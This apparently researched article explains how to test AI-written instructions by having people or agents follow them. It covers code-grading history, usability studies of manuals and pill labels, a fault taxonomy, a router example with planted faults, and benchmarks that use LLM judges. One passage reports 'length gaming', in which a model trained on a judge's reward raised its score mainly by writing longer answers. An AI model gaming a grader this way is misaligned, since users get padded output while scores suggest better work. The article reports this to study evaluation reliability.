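# Testing AI-written instructions by having people or agents follow them

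## What it means to test instructions by following them

Testing instructions by following them means giving them to someone who carries out the steps, then checking whether that person ended up with what they wanted. People usually judge instructions just by reading them. Technical writers have long tested manuals by having people follow them, which is a form of usability testing, and programmers grade code in much the same way. The method works equally well for the recipes, repair guides and instructions for changing phone settings that AI models now write on request, although evaluators mostly grade those answers by reading them.

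Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to silence his phone at night except for calls from his daughter. The chatbot replies with six steps. These steps form a *procedure*, an ordered set of steps meant to reach a stated goal. The *follower* is whoever carries them out. It can be a person, a software agent (a program that operates a device on its own) or a simulated user (a language model playing the person who asked).

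The *start state* is the condition of the device, software, materials and follower before the first step. Here it includes the phone's make and software version, whether the daughter's number is in the contacts, and how familiar the man is with settings menus. The *outcome check* tests the final state to decide whether the follower reached the goal. Here it requires two calls after quiet hours begin, one from the daughter, which must ring, and one from a stranger, which must stay silent. Both are needed because the daughter's call would also ring if the man had never switched on quiet hours, and the stranger's would also stay silent if the phone silenced everybody.

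*Execution-based evaluation* means judging instructions by what happens when someone carries them out, not by how they read. Instructions that look correct can easily fail in use. If the daughter's number is missing from the contacts, an expert comparing the six steps with the manual may find nothing wrong, but the man will still get stuck at the step where he has to pick her name. The same steps work if someone adds her number beforehand. A test result therefore applies to a particular procedure, follower and starting state, and it can change if any of these changes.

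### How often people ask AI models for instructions

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used an automated classifier to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic, and found that about 8.5% fall under how-to advice. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure as a reason for building a benchmark of everyday procedures.

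The figure probably understates the demand for procedures, because the classifier counted cooking and recipes separately. How-to advice is part of a wider group, practical guidance, which also includes tutoring, health and fitness advice, and brainstorming. That group makes up 28.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide but only 14.7% of the Australian conversations that *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported more than 1 billion users and still listed practical guidance among the leading uses.

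With that many users, even a low failure rate affects a lot of people. But these figures measure what people ask, not how many carry out the steps or how many of those succeed.

### How researchers came to grade code by running it

AI-written code went through the shift from reading to running some years ago. Researchers used to grade a program by comparing it with a reference solution, often with BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short runs of words two texts share. *ProxyWar* (2026), which traces this history, gives the formula:

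BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word runs in the new text that also occur in the reference, wₙ is the weight for that length, and BP is a penalty for texts that are too short. Two programs that behave identically can get a low score only because their variable names differ. A later version, CodeBLEU, also compares the programs' structure and the flow of data through them, but it still needs a reference solution and cannot show whether the program works.

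The opposite error matters more for anyone who has to use the result. *EVM-QuestBench* (2026) points out that code can get a high score for closely resembling the reference even if it crashes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) found much the same for AI tools that turn compiled programs back into readable code, with correlations between BLEU and correctness ranging from -0.13 to 0.35. The paper describes this as no correlation. The top of the range is arguably a weak correlation, but it is too weak to grade by.

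Researchers therefore began to run the code. In 2019, researchers working on turning pseudocode into programs counted a program as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on an input and compares the output with a known answer. Researchers working on translation between programming languages did the same in 2020. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* then introduced HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes a function from a short description and the function is run against such tests. Its measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes.

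Running the code still left room for dispute, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to include. *Route-Align-Verify for Functional Correctness in Code Generation* (2026) recounts how EvalPlus added much stronger tests to existing benchmarks and showed that weak tests can make models look more capable than they are. An outcome check on a phone can have the same weakness if the tester only places the daughter's call.

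A recipe has no equivalent of the unit test. Chang and colleagues distinguish "executable" procedures, where running the steps shows whether they are correct, from "descriptive" ones, where a model can only write the steps down. Most household and legal tasks are descriptive. They lack an executor (something to carry out the steps) and an automatic oracle (a way to check the result automatically). In one of the paper's examples, the reference recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker calls for 15 minutes on high with the lid on, then two to three hours on low with the lid off. A model's version said to cook on low until the glaze thickened, without mentioning the lid or a cooking time. To test how much those omissions matter, someone has to buy nuts, spend an afternoon cooking them and judge whether the glaze is crisp, then use new nuts for any second attempt.

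A phone setting is an easier case because the phone stores it in a form that software can check. But somebody has to write the check for that phone and software version, and put the phone into the right starting state before every attempt. Some code has this problem too. The programs in *EVM-QuestBench* carry out transactions on a blockchain, a shared ledger. They depend on prerequisites and on a state that other users can change, which makes them more like a repair job than a sorting function.

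### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The choice between reading instructions and trying them out predates AI models. Karen Schriver (1989), in *Evaluating text quality*, divided methods of testing a document into text-focused, expert-judgment-focused and reader-focused, and discussed the advantages of the reader-focused ones. She stressed that even experienced writers often need help finding the problems in a text.

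Göpferich (2009), in *Determining the skopos adequacy of non-instructive texts*, gives readability formulas as an example of text-focused methods. The formulas are quick to use, but they measure only certain features of vocabulary, syntax and style. Experts notice far more, though Göpferich quotes Schriver's warning that expert methods "should not be used in isolation". Göpferich also explains that instructions suit testing by use better than other texts because readers act on them, and an observer can see from those actions how the readers understood the words. With a text like the diabetes article Göpferich studied, a researcher has to find out what readers understood in some other way.

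Schriver's reader-focused class covers both readers who explain a text and readers who act on it, and in 1989 there were no language models to stand in for either. A finer order helps here. It ranks evidence by how much of a real attempt the test contains, and the phone example can run through it:

1. **Comparing texts.** The tester measures the overlap between the chatbot's six steps and the manufacturer's. A correct route through a different menu scores badly.
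2. **Having an expert or an LLM judge read.** An LLM judge is a language model that reads instructions and rules on whether they would work. Either kind of judge can catch a wrong menu name. Both can miss a gap that they fill in from their own knowledge without noticing.
3. **Asking readers what they understood.** This catches misreadings that experts would not predict. The US government guide *Usability testing* describes a National Cancer Institute brochure on skin cancer whose readers followed the information perfectly well. But its title was "People of Color Get Skin Cancer, Too", and they took it to be meant for African-Americans alone. The team renamed it "Anyone Can Get Skin Cancer", and in the next round every reader said the brochure was for them.
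4. **Simulating.** A language model plays the man, and perhaps another program plays the phone. The result is only as good as the imitation.
5. **Having an agent act.** A software agent works through the steps on a working phone, and the outcome check reads the setting afterwards. Something has now really changed. But the agent may know phone menus much better than the man does, or handle them worse.
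6. **Having people act.** Someone like the man tries the steps while the tester watches, and then the tester places the two calls.
7. **Observing ordinary use.** The man does it at home, on his own phone, because he wants to sleep. Nothing about the attempt is artificial, but the tester no longer controls the start state and may never learn whether the stranger's call stayed silent.

The list ranks tests by how direct they are, so a careless test near the top can be less useful than a careful one lower down. For example, if three colleagues who already own the phone and know its menus follow the instructions, their results are poor evidence of how a confused first-time user would do.

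Whether testers need to follow the instructions or only read them also depends on the purpose of the test. *Reader-focused text evaluation*, a review of the methods, distinguishes verifying that a document works from troubleshooting it and from choosing between versions. For troubleshooting, a quick reading is often enough, since a real fault is worth fixing however the tester found it. Verification requires more, because a reader who finds no fault has not shown that someone following the instructions would reach the goal.

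### Repeating a dose and counting out the pills

A study of prescription labels by Terry Davis of Louisiana State University and colleagues, published in December 2006, suggests that the step from understanding instructions to acting on them is larger than it may look. The researchers recruited 395 English-speaking patients at three primary care clinics that mainly served poor communities. Each patient looked at five labelled pill bottles and described how they would take each medicine. Physicians who knew nothing about the patients marked the answers, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave the dose, the timing and the duration.

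*Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) reports that 374 of the 1,975 answers (about 19%) were wrong. About half of the wrong answers got the dosage wrong. Patients commonly said, for instance, that they would give a child a tablespoon of amoxicillin when the label called for a teaspoon. Because the errors were spread across patients, 47% of patients misunderstood at least one of the five labels, according to MDedge's *Literacy Affects Drug Label Reading*.

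All of that is evidence about understanding. For one bottle, a cough medicine, the researchers went a step further. Its label read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", and 84% of patients stated the instruction correctly. The researchers then asked those patients to count out the pills for one day. MDedge gives the results by reading level:

| Reading level | Patients | Counted out the right number |
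|---|---|---|
| Adequate (9th grade and above) | 206 | 80% |
| Marginal (7th to 8th grade) | 114 | 63% |
| Low (6th grade and below) | 75 | 35% |

If those percentages are shares of each whole group, about 263 of the 395 patients, or 67%, produced the right number. That would mean around 70 people could state the instruction but not count out the dose. Michael Wolf, who led the study with Davis, told Northwestern University (2006) that mistakes were surprisingly common at every level of literacy, and mainly blamed awkward wording.

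The count was also easier to score than the interview, because anyone can see whether there are four pills on the table. The physicians disagreed about 147 of the spoken answers, which then went to a second panel for a majority vote.

In the order above, the pill count is a case of people acting, but on only part of the task, and it is still an imperfect outcome check. It requires a small multiplication, and Davis and colleagues acknowledged that the errors may reflect trouble with numbers more than trouble with reading. A patient can follow the label correctly by taking two tablets at breakfast and two at supper without working out that this makes four. The researchers also did not watch the patients at home. AHRQ's *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels* (2011), a US government summary, notes that the study did not directly evaluate whether misunderstanding led to medication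 errors.

In a later trial that came closer to the real task, McManus and colleagues (2018) had 76 hospital patients sort five medicines into a pill box covering 24 hours. The systematic review *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* includes this trial. Some patients had standard labels such as "Take two twice daily", while others had labels that spelled out the times, along the lines of two tablets in the morning and two in the evening. The trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups overall, although most people reading the two versions side by side would expect the second to do much better. Patients who said they found instructions hard to understand did do better with the new labels. But this was a pilot, small enough to miss a modest benefit, and its size also makes the subgroup result only weak evidence.

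## Why people fail when they follow instructions

In the pill studies, a researcher put each label in front of the patient, which nobody does at home. People start on a task before they have read the instructions, skip whatever looks irrelevant, and go back to the text when they get stuck, so they can fail even when every step is correct. Documentation researchers have watched people do this since the 1980s, mostly with word processors and video recorders. Those machines are obsolete, but people probably use a chatbot's instructions on a phone the same way.

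### Acting first and reading later

*The Minimal Manual* (Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues, 1987) describes how office workers taught themselves a word processor from the manuals of the day. One of them, flipping through the pages, said, "This is just information." Learners often tried an exercise as soon as the manual previewed it, which could change the state of the machine so that the real exercise no longer worked. They also went on to the next step without checking that the last one had worked, and then their screen didn't match the one the manual described.

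The team, most of them at IBM, wrote a shorter manual to suit these habits. It had 45 pages, less than a quarter the length of the commercial one, and learners created their first document after seven pages rather than seventy. It also included instructions for recovering from the most common mistakes.

The first experiment put 19 people in a mock office for up to three days, with ringing phones and memos to type. People with the short manual needed 40% less learning time and completed 2.7 times as many subtasks. Part of that gap occurred because some people with the commercial manual ran out of time before the advanced tasks. On the three basic tasks, the advantage was 50%.

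In the second experiment, an observer sat beside each of 32 people for a day. Those with the short manual completed 58% more subtasks. The observers logged 6,885 errors, or about 215 per person, and people spent almost half their time recovering from them. Users of the short manual made fewer of the three serious errors it was designed to address. They also made 20% fewer errors overall and spent 10% less time recovering, but neither difference was statistically significant. Skipping text and losing track between the manual and the screen made up less than 3% of the errors. That seems low given how much Carroll and colleagues emphasize skipping, though an observer may well log a skipped sentence as a wrong menu choice.

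One critic objected that the short manual was based on the commercial one, so it might just have been a better second draft. van der Meij and Lazonder (1993), in *Assessment of the minimalist approach to computer user documentation*, therefore wrote a short and a conventional manual from scratch at the same time and tested them on 25 adults, most of whom had under ten hours' experience with computers. The short manual's users completed about 50% more tasks in a test after training. On simple word-processing tasks, they spent 14% of their time on errors, compared with about 35% for the others. But both groups corrected only about half of their mistakes on those tasks, so the recovery notes may have saved time without helping users correct a larger share of their mistakes.

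Many people never open the manual. *Why don't people read the manual?* (Novick and Ward, 2006) used in-depth interviews with 25 computer users and found that they avoided both paper manuals and online help. They were as likely to ask a colleague or experiment on their own as to use either. They complained mainly that they could not think of the right search terms for online help and that its explanations were disappointing. *Toward a more accurate view of when and how people seek help...* (2007) confirmed, through 40 interviews and 11 workplace observations, that people use help very little. *Life is too short to RTFM* collected questionnaires from 170 people over seven years and found that most people do not read the manuals for household and personal products.

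People who ask a chatbot for instructions have chosen to look for help. They can describe the problem in their own words and ask for a simpler explanation, so it is more like asking a colleague than searching a help system. They may still start the task before reading the whole answer, which is a common cause of failure. A test will miss this if the tester tells participants to read everything first.

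### Getting through a task once and remembering it

People also differ in how many steps they read before acting. In *Interleaving reading and acting while following procedural instructions*, Duggan and Payne (2001) had 32 students operate a simulated video recorder through tasks of 14 steps. The students saw either one step at a time or three or four together, and the text always disappeared before they could press anything. They went wrong on about 1.6 of the 14 steps when they saw several at once, compared with 0.6 when they saw one at a time. But when they later repeated the tasks without instructions, they did better if they had seen several steps at once, going wrong on about 3.2 steps compared with 4.0 if they had seen them one at a time.

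In another experiment, 40 students could consult the full text whenever they liked, but half of them had to click to a separate screen to see it. This half looked at the text only 8.25 times per task on average, so they must often have done more than one step from memory. They took 207 seconds per task, against 170 for the others, with no reliable difference in errors. Later, without the text, the same half were faster than the others (88 seconds against 110) and made fewer mistakes.

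Instructions that are best for a first attempt can therefore be worse for learning. Detailed steps and examples that closely match the task help people get through it once. More general explanations make readers work some things out themselves, which takes more effort at first but helps them remember the procedure and adapt it to other cases. A tester has to know whether the follower needs only to complete the task or also to learn it. Someone who sets up quiet hours on a phone once a year only needs to get through it, but someone who will be changing a wound dressing every day should also be tested without the instructions.

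The experiments also bear on the layout of a test. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on the phone they are trying to change has to switch between apps, much like the students with two screens. Reading it on a laptop beside the phone is a different test of the same text, because they can check every step at a glance. Duggan and Payne also set up their recorder so that a wrong button only produced a beep. On a real device, a wrong button may open another menu or change a setting, so the same slip could have far worse consequences.

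*Using Instructions in Procedural Tasks* (Eiríksdóttir and Catrambone, 2007) reports an experiment in which four groups did two macramé tasks, which involve tying cord into patterns. People who could use the instructions however they liked finished fastest, followed by those who had to study them first, then those who had to try the task first and look things up. People without detailed instructions were slowest. So it is usually best for a tester to hand over the text and let followers use it in their own way, rather than make them read everything first.

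### What a step needs besides the action

*The four components of a procedure* (Van Der Meij and Gellevij, 2004) divides a procedure into goals, prerequisite states, unwanted states, and actions with the reactions that follow them. Unwanted states cover warnings and help with problems. For each step, a tester can ask what must already be true, what the follower does, what should happen then, and what to do if something else happens.

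For the man who wants to hear only his daughter's calls at night, an AI model might write just the action, "Tap Allowed People and choose your daughter". A fuller version would first tell him that her number must be in his contacts. It would add that her name should then appear under Allowed People, and that if he cannot find her, he should save her number and open the list again. This is about three times as long, and many people will not need the extra lines, but without them he cannot tell whether a failure comes from the phone, the instructions or his own mistake.

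The reason for a step can also matter. *Making sense of step-by-step procedures* argues that users can probably carry out a bare sequence of steps but may find it meaningless. The research it reviews supports adding "functional coordinating information" (roughly, what each group of steps is for), but offers little evidence that real-life details improve understanding.

Manuals have often left out how to recover from mistakes. *A Review on Error-Inclusive Approaches to Software Documentation and Training* (van der Meij and Flacke, 2020) describes a 1996 audit in which one-third of software manuals had no error support, and a 2009 follow-up that found only modest improvements. The review recommends putting help immediately after the step where people are likely to go wrong, because a person who has made one mistake tends to make further mistakes that compound it. The evidence for this advice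 is limited. Two studies from the 1990s favoured it, but a later comparison in online help found no advantage, perhaps because the users already had some experience.

The manual that van der Meij and Lazonder wrote has a good example of such a note. To search a text, users typed a word and pressed F2. By then they had learned to finish nearly everything with Enter, but pressing it here added an unwanted code to the search. A note just below the step described the code, explained that they had pressed Enter instead of F2, and told them to delete the code and press F2. The note described the code first because people need to notice a mistake before knowing its cause can help them, and so that anyone who didn't see the code could skip the rest.

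### A fault list for coding what goes wrong

A tester who watches a session sees *use errors*, which are actions or missed actions by the follower that lead to a result other than the intended one. Some are slips, but many have a cause in the text. The table lists nine such causes and the behaviour that tends to reveal each.

| Fault in the text | What the tester is likely to see |
|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The follower cannot carry out a step that is itself correct |
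| Missing step | The screen or object does not match the next step |
| Wrong order | The follower has to undo finished work |
| Missing or wrong quantity | The follower guesses, or obeys exactly and gets a bad result |
| Unfindable object | The follower hunts around and tries things with similar names |
| No sign of success | The follower repeats a step that worked, or carries on after one that failed |
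| No recovery | The follower starts again or switches the device off |
| Wrong level of detail | The follower asks what a step means, or skips lines that matter |
| Late warning | The follower reads the warning after doing the damage |

In *Designing Procedures as a Foundation for Instructions*, Jansen and Steehouder (1997) collected several examples from published documents. The manual for a video recorder told owners to set a switch to PAL or MESECAM depending on the television signal they received. That was correct, but many buyers would not have known which signal their country used. Jansen and Steehouder suggest adding a step that explains how to find out or, better, a table of countries. The instructions for a tent mentioned the plastic rain caps for the tops of the poles only after the tent was standing.

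Jansen and Steehouder's paper also contains a wrong number, apparently by accident. A Dutch regulation required applicants to add 4.5% to their taxable income and check that the result did not exceed 43,000 guilders. Jansen and Steehouder sensibly propose doing this calculation for applicants and asking only whether their income is above a fixed limit, which they print as 41,184 guilders. But 43,000 divided by 1.045 is 41,148, so two digits seem to have been swapped. An applicant with an income of 41,160 guilders could follow the simplified version perfectly and wrongly conclude that they qualified, while the longer version would have given them the right answer. A reader would have to redo the division to catch the error.

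People following instructions can fail to find an object that is right in front of them. In the word processor that Carroll and colleagues studied, people who wanted to remove a blank line had to delete a "carrier return control character". No beginner would think to look for that. The short manual called the topic "Deleting blank lines".

The same team found that a warning can come too late even when it is in the same sentence as the step it affects. An early version of their manual told learners to turn the system off, but to be sure to remove all diskettes first. Learners seemed to be acting as they read, and switched the system off before they reached the second half of the sentence, even though it was in capitals. The team moved the instruction about diskettes to the front. DOE's *Prerequisite Actions* (1992), part of a US Department of Energy standard for writing procedures, requires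 warnings to appear just before the step they affect and on the same page. That would rule out a warning at the end of the document, but the diskette example suggests checking the order of words within the step too.

The right level of detail is harder to set by rule. HSE's *Human factors*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, advises matching it to the user, the task and the consequences of failure. Jansen and Steehouder warn that very elementary steps, such as putting the plug in the socket, can bore or irritate readers. But they also want nearly everyone to manage each step, because errors add up. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, each of which 95% of followers get right. If failures at different steps are independent and nobody recovers from one, about 60% of followers (0.95¹⁰) will reach the end. At 99% per step, about 90% will, so a step that only one person in twenty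 gets wrong is still worth fixing.

Some faults fit two codes. The video recorder's switch could count as a missing precondition, since the owner needs to know the signal, or as a missing step. A workable rule is to code by the repair, so that a fault is a missing step if the writer has to add an action and a missing precondition if the writer has to mention something that must already be true. The tester should separately note whether each fault is a *critical failure*, meaning one serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. A slightly wrong dose may well be critical, but a slightly wrong button name usually isn't, because people find the button anyway.

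### Menus that do not exist

The makers of these manuals had the product in front of them, but a language model usually doesn't. It may have learned from manuals, forum posts and help pages for many versions of a device, and it can combine them into steps that look right but don't work. Testers should therefore split the code for unfindable objects. Before concluding that the follower overlooked a menu, they should check whether it exists on the device and, if not, whether it exists in another version.

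The right fix for a step that names a missing menu depends on whether any version has that menu. If an older version has it, the instructions may work for people who still use that version, and the fault is a missing precondition. The model should have asked which version the user had, or given a route for each. If no version has the menu, the step is wrong for everyone. When readers must meet several conditions, Jansen and Steehouder advise starting with the one that the fewest readers will meet, allowing for how long each takes to check. A line at the top such as "These steps are for version 12 or later" can save people with earlier versions ten minutes.

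An invented menu is also harder to detect than an ordinary omission. Someone following the slow-cooker recipe that Chang and colleagues examined might notice that it gives no cooking time. Someone told to open a menu that doesn't exist has a definite name to look for and no way of knowing when to stop, so they may settle for the nearest match. In Carroll and colleagues' second experiment, choosing irrelevant or advanced menu branches was among the five most frequent errors, even though those people had manuals with real menus.

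A model can also invent a sign of success, such as a green tick that the device never shows. The follower then repeats a step that has already worked. Followers may do the same when the instructions give no sign of success, so a tester has to compare the instructions with the device to tell which problem occurred.

The error counts from the 1980s and 1990s don't show how often AI models make these mistakes. They come from people learning whole programs from manuals, often over a full day. A chatbot's answer usually covers one task, and the user can ask follow-up questions, such as why a menu is missing.

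### A router reset with four planted faults

A tester can check whether a session would catch such faults by planting some on purpose. Suppose a woman has forgotten both her Wi-Fi password and the admin password for her router's settings. Her laptop and television are still connected, but she has bought a new phone and cannot get it online at home. She asks for instructions to reset the router and set a new Wi-Fi password, and gets these:

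1. Check that the router is on and its power light is steady.
2. Find the small hole marked Reset on the back.
3. Push a straightened paper clip into the hole, press the button inside and let go.
4. Wait about two minutes, until the power light stops flashing.
5. On your phone, join the Wi-Fi network named on the router's label, using the Wi-Fi password printed there.
6. Open a browser, enter the router address from the label and sign in with the printed admin password.
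7. Open the Internet page, enter the username and password from your internet provider and tap Save. Find these before you reset the router, because the reset erases them.
8. Go to Advanced, then Security Centre, then Password.
9. Type a new password of at least 12 characters in both boxes.
10. Tap Apply.

The router is invented, so its behaviour can be set in advance. Holding the button for ten seconds makes all the lights go out and erases the settings. A short press only restarts the router. After either, the power light flashes for about two minutes. The Wi-Fi password is on a page called Wireless, and there is no Security Centre. When someone changes the Wi-Fi password, the router disconnects every device. The network still has the name on the label. The outcome check passes if her phone can join with the new password and open a web page with mobile data off, and the password on the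 label no longer works.

Step 3 is missing a quantity, the time to hold the button, so she presses it for only a second. The router restarts, the light flashes and then steadies, and at step 4 the reset seems to have worked. She notices a problem only at step 5, when the password on the label fails because her old one is still in force. She will probably blame her typing. After a few tries she may press the button again, and if she holds it down out of annoyance, the reset will work. That attempt would count towards the completion rate despite the fault, so the tester should code the text at step 3 as well as the result. The repaired step would read "Hold the button for ten seconds, until all the lights go out."

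The warning comes too late, in step 7. By the time she reads it, the router has lost the provider's username and password, and the television and laptop are offline too. She loses five minutes if the letter from the provider is in a drawer, but if she has to ring a helpline that doesn't open until Monday, she is worse off than before she asked. An expert who reads all ten steps before judging them would see the warning in time and might not notice that it is in the wrong place. It should come before step 1, so that she can find the letter before she starts.

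Step 8 sends her to a menu that does not exist. Under Advanced she finds Administration, which has a Password page for changing the admin password, not the Wi-Fi one. That page also has two boxes and an Apply button, so she can complete steps 9 and 10 there, and a message confirms that the router has saved the new password. She thinks she has finished. The mistake shows up only in the outcome check, because her phone is still using the password on the label. The fix is to replace the route in the instructions with one to the Wireless page.

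If she does find the Wireless page, she reaches step 10, which doesn't describe what success looks like. When she taps Apply, the phone drops off the network and the browser shows an error. The change has worked, and she only needs to rejoin with the new password, but it looks as if she has broken something. Carroll and colleagues found that new users typically switched a machine off to start again. If she goes back to the paper clip instead, and this time holds the button down, she erases everything she has just done. One more sentence in the instructions would prevent this: "Your phone will disconnect; join the network again with your new password."

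A single session is unlikely to reveal all four faults. If she never gets past step 5, the tester learns nothing about steps 6 to 10, and if she changes the admin password by mistake, the phone never disconnects. In Carroll and colleagues' second experiment, when someone had made no progress in recovering from an error for 20 minutes, the observer restored the system to its state just before the error. The tester could do the same here by holding down the reset button for her and letting her continue from step 4. If she then reaches the goal, the attempt is an *assisted completion*, meaning it succeeded only after the tester stepped in, and it should not count as a success for the instructions. Alternatively, the tester could repair step 3 and give the new text to someone else, since the first participant now knows about the button.

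## Screening instructions by reading them first

A tester could find some of the four faults in the router instructions without touching a router. Anyone comparing the ten steps with the manufacturer's manual would probably notice that step 3 doesn't say how long to hold the button, and that the manual doesn't mention a Security Centre. That comparison takes a few minutes, whereas a session takes much longer and somebody has to set the router up again afterwards. So it makes sense to read instructions first and run trials only on some of them. A language model can read them for less than a cent per text, and two benchmarks from 2026 measure how well that works.

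### Mining procedures from the web

Chang and colleagues released How2Everything in February 2026. They started with 980,000 web pages that a classifier had labelled as tutorials or how-to guides, sampled across 14 topics from cooking to law. They then processed the pages in five stages, using the language model GPT-4.1 for all but the second:

1. Extract a goal and an ordered list of steps from each page that has them.
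2. Drop procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, and those that keep repeating the same phrases.
3. Drop unsuitable kinds of task, such as pure calculation, creative writing and lists of tips that could go in any order.
4. Rewrite each goal to be more specific, and list the tools and materials that the steps mention. This leaves fewer valid ways to reach the goal, so comparing an answer with the original steps is fairer.
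5. Check once more for nonsense.

This left 351,162 procedures and cost $5,717. Chang and colleagues set aside 7,000 of them, 500 per topic, as a benchmark called How2Bench and kept the rest for training.

The third stage also drops any task that involves a website, an app or a computer terminal, because menus change and nobody can verify such steps just by reading them. It also drops tasks tied to a particular product. This filter would exclude both setting the phone's quiet hours and resetting the router, so the benchmark's scores are only indirect evidence about device instructions.

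### What counts as a critical failure

The model being tested gets the goal, the list of resources and the number of steps in the original instructions, which serve as the reference. It must write exactly that many steps, each one a short sentence. An LLM judge then looks for critical failures.

A *critical failure* is a departure from the reference that is serious enough to prevent the goal or make the steps unusable as instructions. It can be an omission, an extra action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or any other departure. Steps count as unusable if an expert could make them work but an ordinary follower could not. Different wording doesn't count as a critical failure, and neither do harmless extra steps, changes of order that don't affect the result, or omissions that another step implies. For example, instructions for packing a parcel can leave out removing old labels, since the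 box may be new. But instructions for a wooden toy fail if they say to cut five equal pieces and then arrange them from largest to smallest.

The judge lists every critical failure it finds, and one is enough to fail the text. The score, How2Score, is the share of texts that pass:

Score(D) = (1/|D|) Σ I[J(g, R, S\*, Ŝ) = no failure]

Here D is the set of examples, g the goal, R the resources, S\* the reference steps, Ŝ the model's steps and J the judge's verdict. I equals 1 if the verdict is "no failure" and 0 otherwise. The published prompt, however, gives the judge only the goal and the two sets of steps. It states that the reference steps are guaranteed to work and tells the judge to rely on outside knowledge as little as possible.

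That instruction makes verdicts more consistent, but it also changes the question. The judge no longer decides whether the steps would work, only whether they differ from the reference in a way that seems to matter. One of the prompt's own examples shows the risk. A reference recipe for red lentil dhal soaks the lentils for eight hours, and the prompt treats a version that soaks them for 30 minutes as a critical failure. Split red lentils soften in about 20 minutes of simmering without any soaking, so a cook who followed the "failed" version would probably still get dhal. (The prompt also faults that version for not using an oven, which is fairer, because the goal asked for one.)

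### How often the judge and human readers agree

To check the definition, Chang and colleagues paid three people to read 200 texts and list the critical failures. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how much the readers disagreed and Dₑ is how much they would disagree by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In early pilots, alpha was only 0.273, and many readers either flagged every difference from the reference or missed obvious failures in well-written text. With better training, and three readers chosen for their results on a qualification test, alpha rose to 0.593. This is moderate agreement, but below the 0.667 commonly used as a minimum even for tentative conclusions. When the readers also had to agree on where the first failure occurred, alpha fell to 0.307, so they often agreed that a text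 was broken but not on which step to repair.

GPT-5's verdicts matched the majority verdict of the three human readers on 83.0% of the texts. Individual readers agreed with the other two on 84.7% to 88.5%, so GPT-5 was nearly as good as one more reader. Chang and colleagues then trained a small open model, How2Judge, on 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. Its verdicts matched the human majority on 80.5% of the texts, including 79.6% of those the readers failed and 81.4% of those they passed.

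At those rates, a pass is much less reliable when the model that wrote the instructions is poor, because more of its texts have critical failures. Suppose 20 texts in 100 have one. How2Judge would flag about 16 of them, along with 15 sound texts. Of the 69 that pass, about 4, or 6%, would be bad. If 60 in 100 are bad, it would flag 48 of them and 7 sound texts. Of the 45 or so that pass, 12, or 27%, would be bad. A tester who has some real outcomes to compare with the judge's verdicts can correct the overall pass rate for the judge's errors, but still won't know which of the 45 texts are bad.

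The pass rate also depends on the judge. How2Judge passed 30% of the texts written by the small model Qwen3-4B, while GPT-5 passed 27% of the same texts and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 16%. Changing the judge did not change the ranking of the larger commercial models that Chang and colleagues compared. The scores are therefore reasonable for comparing models, but they are not completion rates.

Individual verdicts can be inconsistent as well. In one published example, the goal is to copy and repair a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) in a machine that runs through a series of temperatures. The reference gives the temperature and time for each stage. Claude Opus 4.5's instructions were to run the program "with appropriate cycling conditions", and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were to use a program optimized for the job. How2Judge passed the first and failed the second for being vague, although neither gives any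 temperatures and a student following either would get stuck at the same point.

### Longer answers score higher

Chang and colleagues also used the judge's verdict as a reward in training. The model writes several answers to each task, and training makes it more likely to write answers that pass. Qwen3-8B scored 38.5% before training. In a preliminary run with no control on length, its score rose to 67.0%, but its answers became 1.53 times as long as the references. When the reward also favoured answers close to the reference length, the score rose only to 48.6%.

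Chang and colleagues call the larger gain "length gaming". In earlier experiments, they found that rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score even when they tried not to add any information. But some of the extra length in the training run may have been useful. The slow-cooker recipe failed because it left out a cooking time and what to do with the lid, and adding those takes more words. They did not run a trial, which could have separated the two explanations because a cooking time would help someone finish the recipe and padding would not.

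Controlling length didn't completely remove its effect. Even when models had to write a fixed number of one-sentence steps, an answer longer by a tenth of the reference's length had about 16% higher odds of passing. Testers who use a judge to choose between two versions should check whether it is simply picking the longer one. The experiments with short manuals also showed that longer text has a drawback for followers, which the score doesn't measure.

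### Valid plans and shuffled steps

Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) adopted the same definition of critical failure in *STEPBENCH* and trained a similar small judge. Their 6,885 procedures come from wikiHow, a site of illustrated how-to articles, and include many for phones and computers. One is for blurring the background in a Zoom call. A small model directed the user to the right menu but told them to pick a replacement background. The judge correctly failed this answer for never selecting Blur, which it could do because the reference named that option. But the references date from early 2025, so if Zoom has moved the menu since then, the judge might fail a correct answer and pass an outdated one.

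The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote plans that the judge considered valid for 92.1% of the goals. But when Rahmani and colleagues gave it all the correct steps in shuffled order, it restored the original order for only 63.0% of procedures. The rate fell from 86.8% for procedures with two steps to 33.1% for those with nine or more.

These results are compatible because the ordering test requires an exact match, even though some steps can be swapped without harm, such as inking a stamp and placing a mat under the page. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct orders, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 76.6 out of 100 on the longest procedures. The plan judge accepts harmless changes of order, but nobody has checked whether it also accepts harmful ones, like the late warning in the router instructions.

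Another task in the benchmark is closer to screening. Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step of a procedure with a step from a different procedure in the same category, then asked models to find the substituted step. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, found it 71.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had the information that exactly one step was wrong, but no reference to compare with. Someone screening a chatbot's answer often has no reference either, and doesn't know whether anything is wrong. If they had reliable steps for the same task, they could give those to the user instead.

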